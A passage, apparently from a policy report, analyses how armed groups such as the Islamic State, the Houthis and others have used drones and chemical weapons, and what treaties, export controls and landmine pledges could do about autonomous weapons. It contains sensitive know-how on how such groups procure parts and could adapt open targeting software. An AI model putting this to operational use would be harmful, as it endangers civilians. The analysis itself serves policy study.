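The deleted clause covered only weapons that are unlawful no matter who uses them. It would not have covered a drone that a trained army can lawfully use against tanks, even though the drone becomes far more dangerous when a patron gives it to a group that attacks markets. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit developing and using them but does not mention transferring them. According to A News, the UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

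The December draft and the published accounts of the adopted report contain no duty to guard depots, mark weapons so that investigators can trace them, report thefts, or check what a buyer will do with the weapons. They also contain no specific rule for a state that supplies autonomous drones to an armed group. States could add all of these rules under the new mandate. The rules would be easier to agree on than a requirement for a human in the loop, because governments that disagree about their own autonomous weapons still share an interest in keeping such weapons from their enemies.

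Warhead locks might also work better against theft than against cheating by states. A thief without the codes would have to rebuild the detonator, which some groups could not do reliably. Software is harder to guard because a group that copied a program for recognising trucks could install it on drones assembled from civilian parts, without receiving a complete weapon from a state.

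## The Islamic State: drones, chemical weapons and rejected limits

The Islamic State, a jihadist group that grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and declared a caliphate across the territory it held in Iraq and Syria. It rejected international law and deliberately massacred civilians, so there is little reason to expect it would have obeyed a rule on human control of weapons. No such rule existed to test this, but the group's use of armed drones and of chemical weapons, which nearly every state has agreed to ban, helps explain why a group that doesn't respect the law might still leave a weapon unused.

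### The drone programme

By 2015 the group had a formal drone unit. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research centre at West Point, examined 21 documents that a researcher had obtained in Mosul. The unit belonged to a brigade under the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. After a flight, its operators filled in a four-page form recording the crew, location, equipment checks and whether the mission succeeded. They also chose from six types of mission, two of which were attacks. The National's *ISIL develops its drone tactics in the skies over Mosul* describes papers from another site that required operators to report daily on their missions and monthly on their difficulties.

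The documents are a small sample, and both completed forms record training flights. But the forms came from different provinces, and they show that the group was planning to arm its drones well before one of them killed anyone.

Most of the drones that the Islamic State later used to drop bombs were ordinary commercial models with cheap modifications. Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) found that the group bought drones and related parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through front companies. *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020), by Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, counts more than 50 companies in over 20 countries that made or distributed goods the group used in all kinds of weapons. The organisation does not suggest that any of these companies knew the group was using their goods.

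The group's first known killing by drone came in October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers took a downed drone back to their base to inspect it and a bomb hidden inside exploded. By January 2017, its pilots were dropping small bombs on troops and vehicles. The campaign grew and collapsed quickly, according to Rassler's figures.

| Period | Reported activity |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | About one drone a day |
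| One day in early 2017 | 70 drones in 24 hours |
| Spring 2017 | 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month |
| September 2017 | Seven sightings in the month |

General Raymond Thomas, who headed US Special Operations Command, said that 70 drones in one day almost halted the Iraqi advance. At one point 12 were overhead, and the troops could only shoot at them with small arms.

The bombs killed few people. US military officials believed the total was more than a dozen, or about one death for every 30 attacks if the group carried out 80 attacks a month for five months. Injuries are harder to count. Rassler writes of dozens, but he also cites a surgeon in Mosul who estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone victims a day, which would be more than a hundred in two weeks. A soldier near Raqqa, in Syria, said in June that drones bombed his area 15 or 16 times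 a day. At that rate, one area would have exceeded the highest monthly count for both countries within a week. Either these witnesses described unusually bad places and days, or the monthly count is much too low.

The drones also frightened people who were never hit. One Mosul resident said you could not leave the house without constantly checking the sky.

Military force ended the campaign, and nothing in Rassler's account suggests that the group chose to stop. In the summer of 2017, US aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. The group lost Mosul and its workshops there at about the same time. The United States and its partners brought in more equipment to disable drones, and the manufacturer DJI changed its software to block flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria.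 The Pentagon's programme against small drones cost $700 million, while the group's own accounts show that it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

### Why the pilots stayed

The pilots steered these drones by remote control and decided when to drop the bombs, so a human was in the loop. The mission form had a space for waypoint coordinates, which suggests that some aircraft could fly part of a route by themselves, though this does not involve selecting targets.

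Drone crews also corrected mortar fire and guided suicide drivers through Mosul's streets by radio or phone. A driver who lost contact could still recognise his target and steer into it, as terminal guidance software would. A group with enough volunteers therefore has less need for such software.

None of the published documents explains why the group kept human pilots. One likely reason is that piloted drones worked. Unlike the armies in Ukraine, the troops around Mosul in early 2017 had few ways to jam them, so the group did not yet need drones that found their own targets.

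Another likely reason is publicity. According to RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), mainstream media heavily covered the group's dramatic aerial footage. A camera can record without a pilot, but a pilot could hover over a tank, keep it in the picture and choose a moment worth showing. The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut sent back no video. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that the Islamic State's videos leave out the drones that troops shot down and probably many of the misses. The videos therefore exaggerate how well the method worked.

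The Islamic State was willing to automate at least part of a weapon. In 2015 a front company set up by one of its weapon designers hired suppliers in North America and Asia to help develop a camera system to detect and track flying objects. Conflict Armament Research thinks the group may have wanted to use it as the basis for an automated anti-aircraft weapon. It found no evidence that anyone completed the system, and some suppliers became suspicious and ended their contracts.

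This is the best evidence on whether the group objected to automatic fire, but it is not conclusive. Cameras that follow an aircraft can also help a human gunner, and the suppliers' contracts did not mention a weapon. Even if the group wanted automatic fire, it was for air defence, where states also accept it. The project makes a principled objection to automation unlikely, but does not show that the group was trying to build drones that would choose people to kill.

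### Do terrorists mind if a weapon is imprecise?

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, identifies three practical problems with weapons that select their own targets. They may attack the wrong target, expensive ones waste money when they fail, and their mistakes bring political, social and moral blame. He expects these problems to restrain states more than terrorist groups. Fishman, a former research director of the Combating Terrorism Center, discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

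How much a drone's imprecision matters depends on what the attacker counts as a mistake. Suppose its software can find a vehicle but can't tell a rocket launcher from a cattle lorry, and a road has one launcher and nine lorries on it. An army that sends the drone to destroy the launcher will hit a lorry nine times out of ten, but a terrorist group that wants to frighten everyone who uses the road can do so by hitting any of the ten vehicles.

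The other two problems are also smaller for such a group. It attacks people who have no defences, so it can use cheaper weapons and loses less money when one fails. An army may face an inquiry if it kills a lorry driver by mistake, but a group that meant to kill civilians may claim such a death as a success.

Ware (2019), in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, called the threat imminent and expected terrorists to want autonomous weapons because they would be cheap, hard to trace and safe for the attacker. Seven years later, the strongest reports of drones attacking with nobody in control, from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, concern national armies. The forecast could still prove right, because the technology has become easier to obtain. *On the Horizon*, a Combating Terrorism Center article on drone terrorism, argues that developments in the Ukraine war keep lowering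 the barriers for violent groups. Fishman adds that freely available AI models can run on fairly simple devices, beyond the reach of companies that monitor their own systems for misuse. He expects terrorists to attack with simple autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons within a few years.

The Islamic State's drone campaign supports only part of Fishman's argument. The group had no qualms about killing civilians, but when it fought as an army, it had some of an army's reasons to want precision. It sent many of its drones against soldiers, tanks, supply lines and ammunition depots, and a bomb the size of a grenade does little to a tank unless it hits. In a street battle, a drone that attacked any armed man it detected could also have killed the group's own fighters.

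Fishman's argument fits much better with attacks on crowds far from any front, where the attacker has no fighters of his own to protect and no particular person to find. But Fishman notes that many terrorist groups calibrate their violence carefully, and a group that needs local support may be blamed for killing the wrong people. A group that tolerates imprecision has one less reason to keep a human in the loop, but it still needs a reason to replace a pilot who is doing the job well.

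### Chlorine and sulphur mustard

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its parties, which include almost every state, to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The treaty's duties fall on states, but lawyers widely regard the ban on use as binding on armed groups too. The Islamic State used chemical weapons despite the ban.

The group's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, added chlorine to about 20 vehicle bombs in 2006 and 2007, and exposed as many as 300 civilians in one incident. Strack (2017), in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, says the chlorine made those bombs no deadlier than the explosives alone. The Islamic State began using chlorine and other industrial chemicals in 2014. From mid-2015 it also fired homemade sulphur mustard, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. The only other non-state group known to have produced a chemical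 warfare agent in useful quantities was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

Estimates of the number of chemical attacks differ widely. Strack counts at least 76 in three years, based on local news and social media, and warns that many of them lack independent verification. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018), in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, put the number at possibly 37, including at least 20 well-supported uses of chlorine, all in Iraq. They consider most available data unreliable, especially for chlorine. Mustard is easier to confirm because laboratories can find traces of it in blood and soil.

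Binder and his colleagues attribute one confirmed death and 39 probable injuries to mustard. A child died at Marea, in northern Syria, in August 2015. For this death they cite a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. An attack on Kurdish forces in Iraq that month accounts for 35 of the injuries. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that doctors later treated a dozen civilians from east Mosul, including a two-month-old baby, for suspected exposure to a blistering agent.

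OPCW investigators later spent a year examining a mustard attack on Marea. According to the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*, they found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Islamic State had fired the agent from artillery. Eleven people who touched the liquid had symptoms. The investigators reconstructed the chain of command and identified four perpetrators, and two members who had done the most to advance the chemical programme.

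The attacks peaked in April 2016, when Strack counted eight. Two months earlier, US forces had captured a leading figure in the programme, whose interrogation led to air strikes on its people and laboratories. Iraqi forces then cut Mosul off from the rest of the caliphate. In 2017, Strack recorded one attack in Syria, in early January, and 12 in Iraq, 11 of them in Mosul. The group lost the city that summer, and Strack had found no further attacks when he wrote in October.

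Drones also reduced the group's need for chemical weapons. Both weapons frightened troops and slowed their advance without killing many of them, but drones were cheaper and easier to use. Chemical shells required specialists and equipment, but the group was short of both and US aircraft were targeting them. Strack thinks drones therefore displaced chemical weapons to some extent.

### Inability, lack of advantage and acceptance of a norm

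A group may leave a weapon unused because it cannot make or obtain it, because another weapon serves it better, or because it accepts that using it is wrong or forbidden. These groups look the same from outside until the weapon becomes both available and useful to them, when only a group that accepts the norm against it will still hold back.

| Weapon the group did not use | Inability | Lack of advantage | Acceptance of a norm |
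|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that choose their own targets | Likely, since there is no sign it had working software | Likely, since piloted drones worked and jamming was limited at first | No evidence |
| Nerve agents | Likely, since its specialists had limited expertise | Unlikely | No evidence |
| Mustard after mid-2017 | Strong evidence, since it had lost Mosul | Some evidence, since drones were cheaper | No evidence |
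| Chemical weapons in attacks abroad | Some evidence, since mustard is hard to transport | Likely, since simpler attacks worked | Weak evidence at most |

For drones, the first two explanations are hard to separate. In 2017 the group probably could not have built a reliable drone that searched for targets on its own, and it had little reason to try. Either would explain why it kept its pilots. Its conduct is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would have kept them if good software had been available and jamming had been heavy.

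The Islamic State's record on chemical weapons is clearer, because it used chlorine and mustard gas when it had them. Ware suggests that international stigma partly explains why terrorists rarely use chemical weapons, cluster munitions and some other arms they could obtain. Stigma may restrain groups that care about their reputation abroad, as some that have renounced landmines do, but it did not stop the Islamic State from using chemical weapons.

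The taboo may still have affected what the group was willing to admit. Binder and colleagues reviewed more than 80 issues of its magazines and weekly newspaper. They found no mention of chemical weapons in the issues published around the time of 16 chemical incidents, although the group regularly celebrated small military successes and showed off its drones. They suggest several possible reasons, including disappointment with the results and fear of moral outrage among supporters. If fear of outrage was the reason, the taboo led the group to hide its chemical attacks but not to stop them.

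Joining the convention did not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined in 2013, but according to Asharq Al-Awsat, its government carried out many more chemical attacks than the Islamic State.

International disarmament probably did more to limit the Islamic State by reducing what it could capture. UN inspectors had dismantled Iraq's chemical weapons plants in the 1990s, and in June 2014, the month the group took Mosul, the OPCW removed the last of Syria's declared chemicals. Strack found no evidence that the group obtained anything beyond basic ingredients from either state's old programme. Samples from Marea showed that the group's mustard was made by a different method from Iraq's, so it had not come from Iraq's old stocks.

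This protection was incomplete. Syria almost certainly kept some chemical weapons, and the Islamic State seized an Iraqi site where old munitions remained in sealed bunkers, although an Iraqi official later said that nobody had broken into them. Still, the two states' disarmament limited the group's options without requiring its consent. If both had kept large, intact arsenals, the group might have acquired nerve agents without having to make them.

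The group hardly used chemical weapons outside Iraq and Syria. The one clear exception is a 2017 plot in Sydney, in which a controller in Syria instructed two brothers to make a device that would release toxic gas. Australian police stopped them long before they had a working device. Mustard is corrosive and difficult to move, and attackers could kill more people with simpler weapons. These practical reasons are enough to explain why the group rarely attempted chemical attacks abroad, without assuming that it thought them wrong.

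### Where the comparison with chemical weapons fails

Chemical weapons depend on physical materials that governments can guard, count or cut off. Binder and colleagues suggest that al-Qaeda in Iraq may have ended its chlorine campaign in 2007 because the Iraqi government appears to have suspended chlorine shipments. The US troop surge, a revolt by Sunni tribes or the arrest of a key leader may instead explain why the campaign ended. The restriction also left Iraq without enough chlorine to treat its drinking water, which led to an outbreak of cholera.

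Nobody can cut off targeting software in the same way. Chlorine gets used up, but a group can copy a program onto a thousand drones and still have the original. The developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Fishman thinks companies hosting open models could watch for abuse and make it harder, but he acknowledges this will not stop terrorists from running models on their own equipment.

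Drones themselves are physical objects, which leaves some room for control. The suppliers who withdrew from the Islamic State's tracking project did so because the customer seemed suspicious, even though cameras were not banned. But commercial drones, cameras and small computers have millions of legitimate users, so governments cannot restrict them as tightly as the ingredients of a nerve agent. Explosives are easier to restrict, and a drone without them can do much less harm. However, controlling explosives would limit all armed drones, so it would give a group no particular reason to keep a human in the loop.

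Mustard also leaves chemical traces, which helped the OPCW attribute the attack on Marea years later. The damage from a drone attack seldom shows whether a person chose the target, so a group that cared about its reputation could deny breaking a rule on human control more easily than it could deny using mustard.

The chemical ban also never had to stop the Islamic State from using a weapon that served it well. Mustard caused few casualties and required scarce experts, and the group had a cheaper substitute within two years. A rule on human control might face a harder test. In early 2017, troops could do little more than shoot at the group's drones, but by the end of that year more of those troops had equipment to disable the drones. A group in that position today would have a stronger reason to want a drone that needs no pilot, and a better chance of finding the software for one.

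## The Houthis and other groups supplied from outside

The Islamic State had no government arming it, so it bought parts through front companies. The Houthis, a movement from Yemen's northern highlands that has held the capital, Sanaa, since 2014, get weapons from Iran. By mid-September 2026 they had also advanced rapidly to take control of the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026).

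The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden in late 2023. The campaign shows more than most about how an armed group picks its targets, because ships have names, owners and destinations, and the Houthis announce which kinds of ship they intend to attack.

### What a person can do after launch

The Houthis have displayed ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, attack drones, uncrewed boats and sea mines. Their fighters have also fired rocket-propelled grenades at ships from close range. People have much more control over some of these weapons than others.

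| Weapon | How it finds a ship | What people can usually do after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | A fighter aims at a ship he can see | Nothing, but the flight lasts seconds |
| Drone or boat steered by video | An operator guides it | Turn it away while the link works |
| Drone with a programmed destination | People choose the place beforehand | Often nothing |
| Ballistic or cruise missile | People choose a ship or an area, and some types home in at the end | Usually nothing |
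| Sea mine | Any ship that sets it off | Usually nothing |

Individual models differ, and outsiders often cannot tell which weapon hit a ship. The British navy's shipping-safety agency frequently reports only an "unknown projectile".

A missile can home in on a ship that a person chose. Suppose a crew picks out a tanker and fires a missile at where it should be in five minutes. At 15 knots, the tanker covers about 2.3 km in that time, so the missile's sensor has to find it again. A human was in the loop because the crew chose that tanker. If a ferry crosses in front and the sensor locks on to it instead, the missile hits a ship nobody chose, but only because it failed to carry out the crew's choice. If the group instead sends a drone to patrol the strait for an hour and attack any tanker its software recognises, nobody has chosen a particular ship. If that drone also has no link to an operator,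 the human is out of the loop.

According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies already use autonomous weapons against warships, radars and missiles, but generally where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision. These weapons would be much more dangerous to civilians in a shipping lane full of merchant crews.

### How the Houthis chose their ships

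The Houthis said they were attacking ships linked to Israel and to countries supporting its campaign in Gaza, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). The panel, which monitors UN sanctions, verified at least 25 attacks on commercial vessels between September 2024 and July 2025. The group's leader claimed more than 1,679 attacks since November 2023, but his total covers a longer period and the whole campaign in support of Gaza, including attacks on Israel.

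Radio warnings are the best evidence that people selected particular ships, because they show that someone had identified each ship and decided what to demand of it before any weapon was launched. In May 2025 the Houthis warned a container ship, the *Dark Ocean*, not to enter the port of Aden, and it diverted to Djibouti. A month later they gave a similar warning to the *Kota Naluri*, which ignored it and unloaded as planned. The panel verified recordings of both conversations.

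Announcements made after an attack are weaker evidence. Castanet's *Vessel ablaze in Gulf of Aden off Yemen* noted, after a likely Houthi missile set a ship on fire in September 2025, that the Houthis can take hours or days to claim an attack. By then the group knows what it hit and can find a reason for the attack, so its claim would read the same if the missile had locked on to the wrong ship.

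People also chose the wrong targets. In January 2024 the British maritime security company Ambrey concluded that the Houthis had mistakenly attacked a tanker carrying Russian oil because outdated public information linked it to Britain. The US database that listed the school in Minab as a military site was similarly out of date. A person who relies on such a record will approve the wrong target even with ample time to decide.

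In July 2026 the Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi Arabia in the Red Sea. On 11 August they attacked the *Tihamah*, a small Egyptian-owned cargo ship anchored near the Bab el-Mandeb. Yemen's transport ministry said four crew members died, and the coast guard said a second strike killed two rescuers, according to Reuters' *Four crew, two rescuers killed in Red Sea attack* (2026). The Houthis said they had hit a ship carrying Saudi military equipment but did not name it. The Maritime Executive's *Four Killed as Houthis Attack Egyptian Ship Supporting Yemen's Government* links the vessel to the Houthis' opponents in the civil war, so the Houthis probably chose it deliberately.

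A ship carrying weapons to an enemy can be a lawful target. The second strike is much harder to defend because it killed two rescuers who had come to help a crew in distress, even though they belonged to an anti-Houthi armed force. If an operator was watching by video, human control gave him a chance to spare them, and he didn't. If nobody was watching, the Houthis fired again at a place where rescuers were likely to be.

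No investigator has publicly verified that a Houthi weapon selected a ship or a person by itself. This offers limited reassurance, because the UN panel had no arms expert when it wrote its 2025 report and left out detailed analysis of weapons. *A Match Made in Hell*, Yoon's post on a blog about armed groups and international law, presents Houthi drone strikes as examples of autonomous weapons in use. Her examples show that the group used drones against oil facilities, airports and a government convoy, but not that software chose any of those targets.

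### Hezbollah, the Sahel, Sudan and Mexico

More than 65 non-state actors had drones by about 2024, according to *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies. Most flew commercial or homemade models, but groups with a state sponsor sometimes had more advanced ones.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran arms, killed four Israeli soldiers with a drone at a base near Binyamina in October 2024. In June 2025 Israel bombed what it called Hezbollah's drone workshops in Beirut's southern suburbs. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that has fought the army since 2023, also have long-range drones. The army blamed the RSF for strikes on Port Sudan, far from the front, in May 2025. It also accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny.

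Other groups use much simpler weapons. In Mali and Burkina Faso, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has dropped explosives on army positions from small commercial drones. Mexican cartels, which have no state sponsor, use the same method against rivals, soldiers and villages.

DIIS found that armed groups preferred targets such as energy plants, ships and airports, and that direct attacks on civilians were unusual. The second finding no longer holds up well. In September 2025 a drone strike that rescuers and residents blamed on the RSF killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher, in Darfur.

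None of these attacks is a verified case of software selecting its own target. A pilot can steer a small quadcopter by video, and a long-range drone can fly to a programmed location, so neither needs such software. When press reports call such a drone "autonomous", the claim that it chose its own target is unverified unless investigators recover its software. DIIS described swarms of drones that coordinate with little human involvement as an emerging threat, not something armed groups already had.

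### Two routes to a weapon that chooses its own target

An armed group could obtain an autonomous weapon from a state or make one from civilian technology. *Cascading chaos*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes two similar routes for military AI in general. A government can develop a weapon and export it, or a group can adapt commercial products using publicly available software and instructions.

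A group supplied from outside gets an engineered, tested product, but its supplier can refuse. UN experts have long linked the Houthi arsenal to Iran. In 2018 a confidential report by the sanctions panel described missiles and drones with characteristics similar to Iranian ones, according to AFP's *UN panel finds further evidence of Iran link to Yemen missiles* (2018). Iran has repeatedly denied supplying them. In June 2025 Yemen's government seized 750 tons of weapons and other illicit material being smuggled in.

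The Houthis now combine the two routes. The panel's 2026 report found that they increasingly assemble weapons themselves from imported parts sold for civilian use, according to i24NEWS, an Israeli broadcaster. It also found that the group's ability to produce weapons had grown markedly since 2018 and 2019, despite restrictions on arms supplies. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, describes a seized consignment that contained both parts resembling those of an Iranian ballistic missile and goods with ordinary civilian uses. Commercial parts have therefore reduced the group's dependence on Iran but not ended it.

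A group that receives weapons can also pass them on. According to South24 Center's *UN Security Council Report Details Houthis' Deepening Alliance with Terrorist Groups* (2025), the panel's 2025 report described unprecedented cooperation between the Houthis and al-Shabaab, a Somali jihadist group, including weapons smuggling. A state that gave the Houthis a drone that selected its own targets might soon be unable to control who used the drone.

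### Whether anyone can stop the second route

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, argues that governments cannot stop the second route once the software has spread. A program costs almost nothing to copy, and inspectors have no rare material to guard, as they do with nuclear weapons. Because the weapons need no pilots, a few people could launch thousands of them. Russell therefore wants states to ban the weapons before manufacturers mass-produce them.

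He is right about copying, but the conclusion about scale is less certain. The software removes the shortage of pilots but not other shortages, because a thousand drones still require a thousand airframes and a thousand explosive charges. Somebody has to buy, store and move these parts, which gives police and customs officers a chance to find them.

Reliability is a further obstacle. Software that recognises vehicles in one setting can fail unexpectedly in another. A group that downloads a program will rarely know what images its developers trained it on, or whether those images resemble the streets where the group plans to fight.

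Testing could reveal such failures, but it takes time, equipment and a place to work unobserved. Sixty test runs without a mistake would give a group about 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below 5 per cent, but only in the conditions it had tested. An army can repeat the tests in rain, at dusk and in a town, which would be difficult for a group hiding from surveillance aircraft. The difficulty of testing matters less to a group that does not care whom it hits, since it can skip the tests and learn from its attacks.

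The strongest doubt for now is whether the Houthis need weapons that choose their own targets. They did enormous economic damage with weapons whose targets people chose. The UN panel reports that traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70 per cent and that the average cost of transporting a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024. Going round Africa instead added about two weeks to each voyage. Most shipowners changed course because they feared an attack, without having suffered one, and software that chose ships by itself would have added little to that fear.

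Drones that attacked any container ship they recognised might even have weakened the Houthis' campaign. The *Dark Ocean* turned away because its captain or owner could expect to be safer by obeying. If obeying had not made ships safer, the Houthis would have had less to bargain with. A group that wants something from particular governments or companies therefore has a selfish reason to keep deciding whom to attack.

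Jamming as heavy as in Ukraine could weaken that reason. With terminal guidance, though, the group could still choose which ships to attack, as long as it could identify them before losing contact.

### Legal review and training by suppliers

The first route depends on governments, and Kwik (2023), in *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups*, looks for ways to make them more careful. He finds two gaps in the law of war. States have no explicit duty to review a weapon they intend only to give away, and no explicit duty to teach the recipients how the technology works.

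States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon they develop or acquire would be unlawful to use in some or all circumstances. Kwik wants a comparable check on weapons meant solely for transfer. A peer reviewer of Kwik's article stressed that this check should cover the circumstances of use as well as the weapon. This is very important for autonomous weapons, because a drone that attacks tanks may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a crowded town. A state that knows the recipients fight in towns should therefore reject the transfer or demand changes.

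Kwik's training would cover what reliability figures mean, how software fails outside the conditions it was built for, why those failures are hard to predict, and why users may be unable to see how it reached a result. Suppose a supplier tells a commander that a drone classifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly. On a road with 10 rocket launchers and 990 lorries, roughly five out of every six vehicles it flagged as launchers would be lorries. This is because real targets are rare, as enemy missiles were among the aircraft over Iraq in 2003. An untrained commander would probably expect only one in 20 of the flagged vehicles to be a mistake.

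Kwik argues that suppliers can be persuaded to do both for strategic reasons, even if they have no interest in the law. Iran plausibly has such reasons. A badly understood weapon could sink a ship carrying Iranian or Chinese cargo, kill enough people to provoke retaliation against Tehran, or miss and waste an expensive shipment.

Secrecy works against the proposal, because a government that denies arming a group cannot publish a legal review of the weapons it sends, and outsiders cannot check whether it carried one out. Training prevents only mistakes, so it would not have protected the *Tihamah*'s rescuers if the second strike was deliberate. It could also make a group that wants to kill civilians better at it. The same peer reviewer complained that the article does not specify which violations autonomous weapons would lead to, and that it treats armed groups as if they were alike. The differences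 between groups are important here because training offers much more to a group that wants to avoid mistakes than to one like the Islamic State.

Yoon agrees with Kwik about the danger but thinks that commercial drones let groups bypass state suppliers altogether. She also thinks training requirements are insufficient without specific guidelines on human control. Both objections are sound, though the first applies less to long-range missiles, which groups cannot yet buy commercially.

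### Which controls work on which route

| | Complete weapons from a state | Parts assembled with a sponsor's help | Civilian drones with open software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Useful, unless the sponsor is the smuggler | Cause delay and expense | Little effect on software, some on hardware |
| Manufacturers' restrictions | The sponsor could build them in | Sellers can refuse suspicious buyers | Work until the group replaces the software |
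| Pressure on the sponsor | Strongest | Weaker as local production grows | None |

The Arms Trade Treaty, the main treaty on arms exports, was adopted in 2013 without a general prohibition on transfers to armed groups. Several states had wanted one during the drafting, as Holtom records in *Prohibiting Arms Transfers to Non-State Actors and the Arms Trade Treaty*. The treaty does forbid a transfer when the exporter knows that the recipient would use the weapons for certain crimes, including attacks on civilians. Kwik notes that this condition would not cover many of the cases that worry him, because a supplier cannot know beforehand that software will misidentify a lorry as a launcher. Iran voted against the treaty and has not joined it.

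The Houthis have been under a UN arms embargo since 2015. Inspectors have caught more smuggling in recent years, partly because air strikes damaged the port of Hodeidah and forced ships to unload at government-held Aden. But The Maritime Executive's *UN report details Houthis attack capabilities* reports that sanctions had not effectively limited the group's purchases. In July 2026 the United States told the Security Council that more than 70 per cent of the restricted dual-use goods seized since January 2025 came from China. The share may be different for goods that were not seized. UN inspectors in Djibouti can examine commercial cargo but cannot seize it.

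In November 2026 the Security Council moved to restrict the parts and chemicals used to make Houthi drones and missiles, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production*. It intends to decide by 11 January which items states must keep from the Houthis, using a list from the expert panel. A short list of hard-to-replace parts could slow production, but a long one would be difficult to enforce because customs categories often don't separate sensitive parts from harmless ones, and Yemen's civilians need many of the same goods. Neither list would cover software that a group can download.

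Brookings wants manufacturers to build restrictions into their products, as the drone maker DJI did when it blocked flights over parts of Iraq and Syria. Such restrictions stop a buyer who uses the product as sold. They also give investigators and companies a reason to look at anyone who tries to remove them. But they do little about openly available software, since a group with one competent programmer can share a modified version with all the other groups.

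Brookings also warns that a ban on autonomous weapons would bind only states and so increase armed groups' advantage. This overlooks the fact that armed groups can get these weapons from states. If states stopped making weapons that select their own targets, sponsors would have none to hand over and insurgents would have none to capture, although groups could still try to build their own.

Pressure on a sponsor has the best chance of affecting how a group uses advanced weapons, because the sponsor can withhold the next shipment or supply only models that require an operator's approval. Iran has had little reason to accept such limits while at war with the United States. If it did accept them, they would have less effect because the Houthis are increasingly able to make drones themselves.

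The Houthis have responded to bargains about whom they attack. They stopped attacking ships during a ceasefire in Gaza and resumed when Israel resumed its campaign. In January 2025 they released the 25 crew members of the *Galaxy Leader*, a ship they had hijacked, after mediation by Oman. Foreign governments could see whether ships were being attacked and whether the crew had been freed, but they would have no comparable way to check a promise that a person had chosen every target.

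## Armed groups and the ban on landmines

The Houthis bargained over whom they would attack, but dozens of other armed groups have promised to give up a weapon, the antipersonnel landmine. Many have agreed to let outsiders check that they comply. Their record is the closest precedent for a rule on human control, because a landmine, like an autonomous weapon, can attack without a person deciding to at that moment.

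### What the ban covers

After a fighter buries a mine under a path and leaves, it may explode that night under a soldier or ten years later under a farmer. A roadside bomb can contain the same explosive, but a fighter hides nearby, watches the path and sets it off by wire or radio. He is in the loop and can let a farmer pass, but he has to stay where a patrol might find him.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans antipersonnel mines that their victims set off. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with armed groups, offers them a matching pledge called the Deed of Commitment. The deed covers factory-made and homemade devices that "effectively explode by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" (Geneva Call, 2023).

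| Device | What sets it off | Under the Deed |
|---|---|---|
| Buried bomb with a sensitive pressure plate | Anyone who steps on it | Forbidden |
| Anti-vehicle mine that a person's weight can set off | A vehicle or a person | Forbidden |
| Anti-vehicle mine that only a vehicle can set off | Any vehicle heavy enough | Allowed |
| Roadside bomb on a wire or radio signal | A fighter who is watching | Allowed |

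The Deed resembles the Red Cross's proposal for autonomous weapons, which would ban those that target people and limit the rest to military objects. It is not a general rule on human control, because it allows mines that only vehicles can set off, and nobody decides when those explode either.

A mine and a drone that searches a road on its own both let a group attack without keeping a fighter at the scene or at a screen. How armed groups respond to the mine ban therefore shows whether they will give up that advantage when they could use a version that needs a person to trigger it. However, a mine is far simpler than such a drone and stays where somebody put it.

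### How the law binds groups that cannot sign treaties

Only states can join the main treaties on war, but some of the rules also apply to armed groups. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, obliges each side in a civil war to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, such as prisoners and the wounded. Additional Protocol II of 1977 also forbids attacks on civilians, but it applies only if a group fighting the government has a responsible command and controls enough territory to sustain its operations. This excludes a terrorist cell in a city flat but may include an insurgent army that holds a province.

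Customary law fills many of the gaps. It consists of rules that states follow consistently because they believe they must. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) cites a Red Cross study that found at least 140 customary rules governing armed groups.

The CCW, the convention under which states are discussing autonomous weapons, originally dealt with wars between states. In 2001 its parties amended Article 1 to cover civil wars. If a state has accepted the amendment, each party to a civil war on its territory must apply the convention's prohibitions and restrictions. A new protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore bind insurgents who never agreed to it, but the amendment allows later protocols to change or exclude this coverage.

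The Mine Ban Treaty does not apply to armed groups themselves, but it requires member states to punish anyone who lays mines on territory under their control. This requirement has little effect where insurgents have driven out the police.

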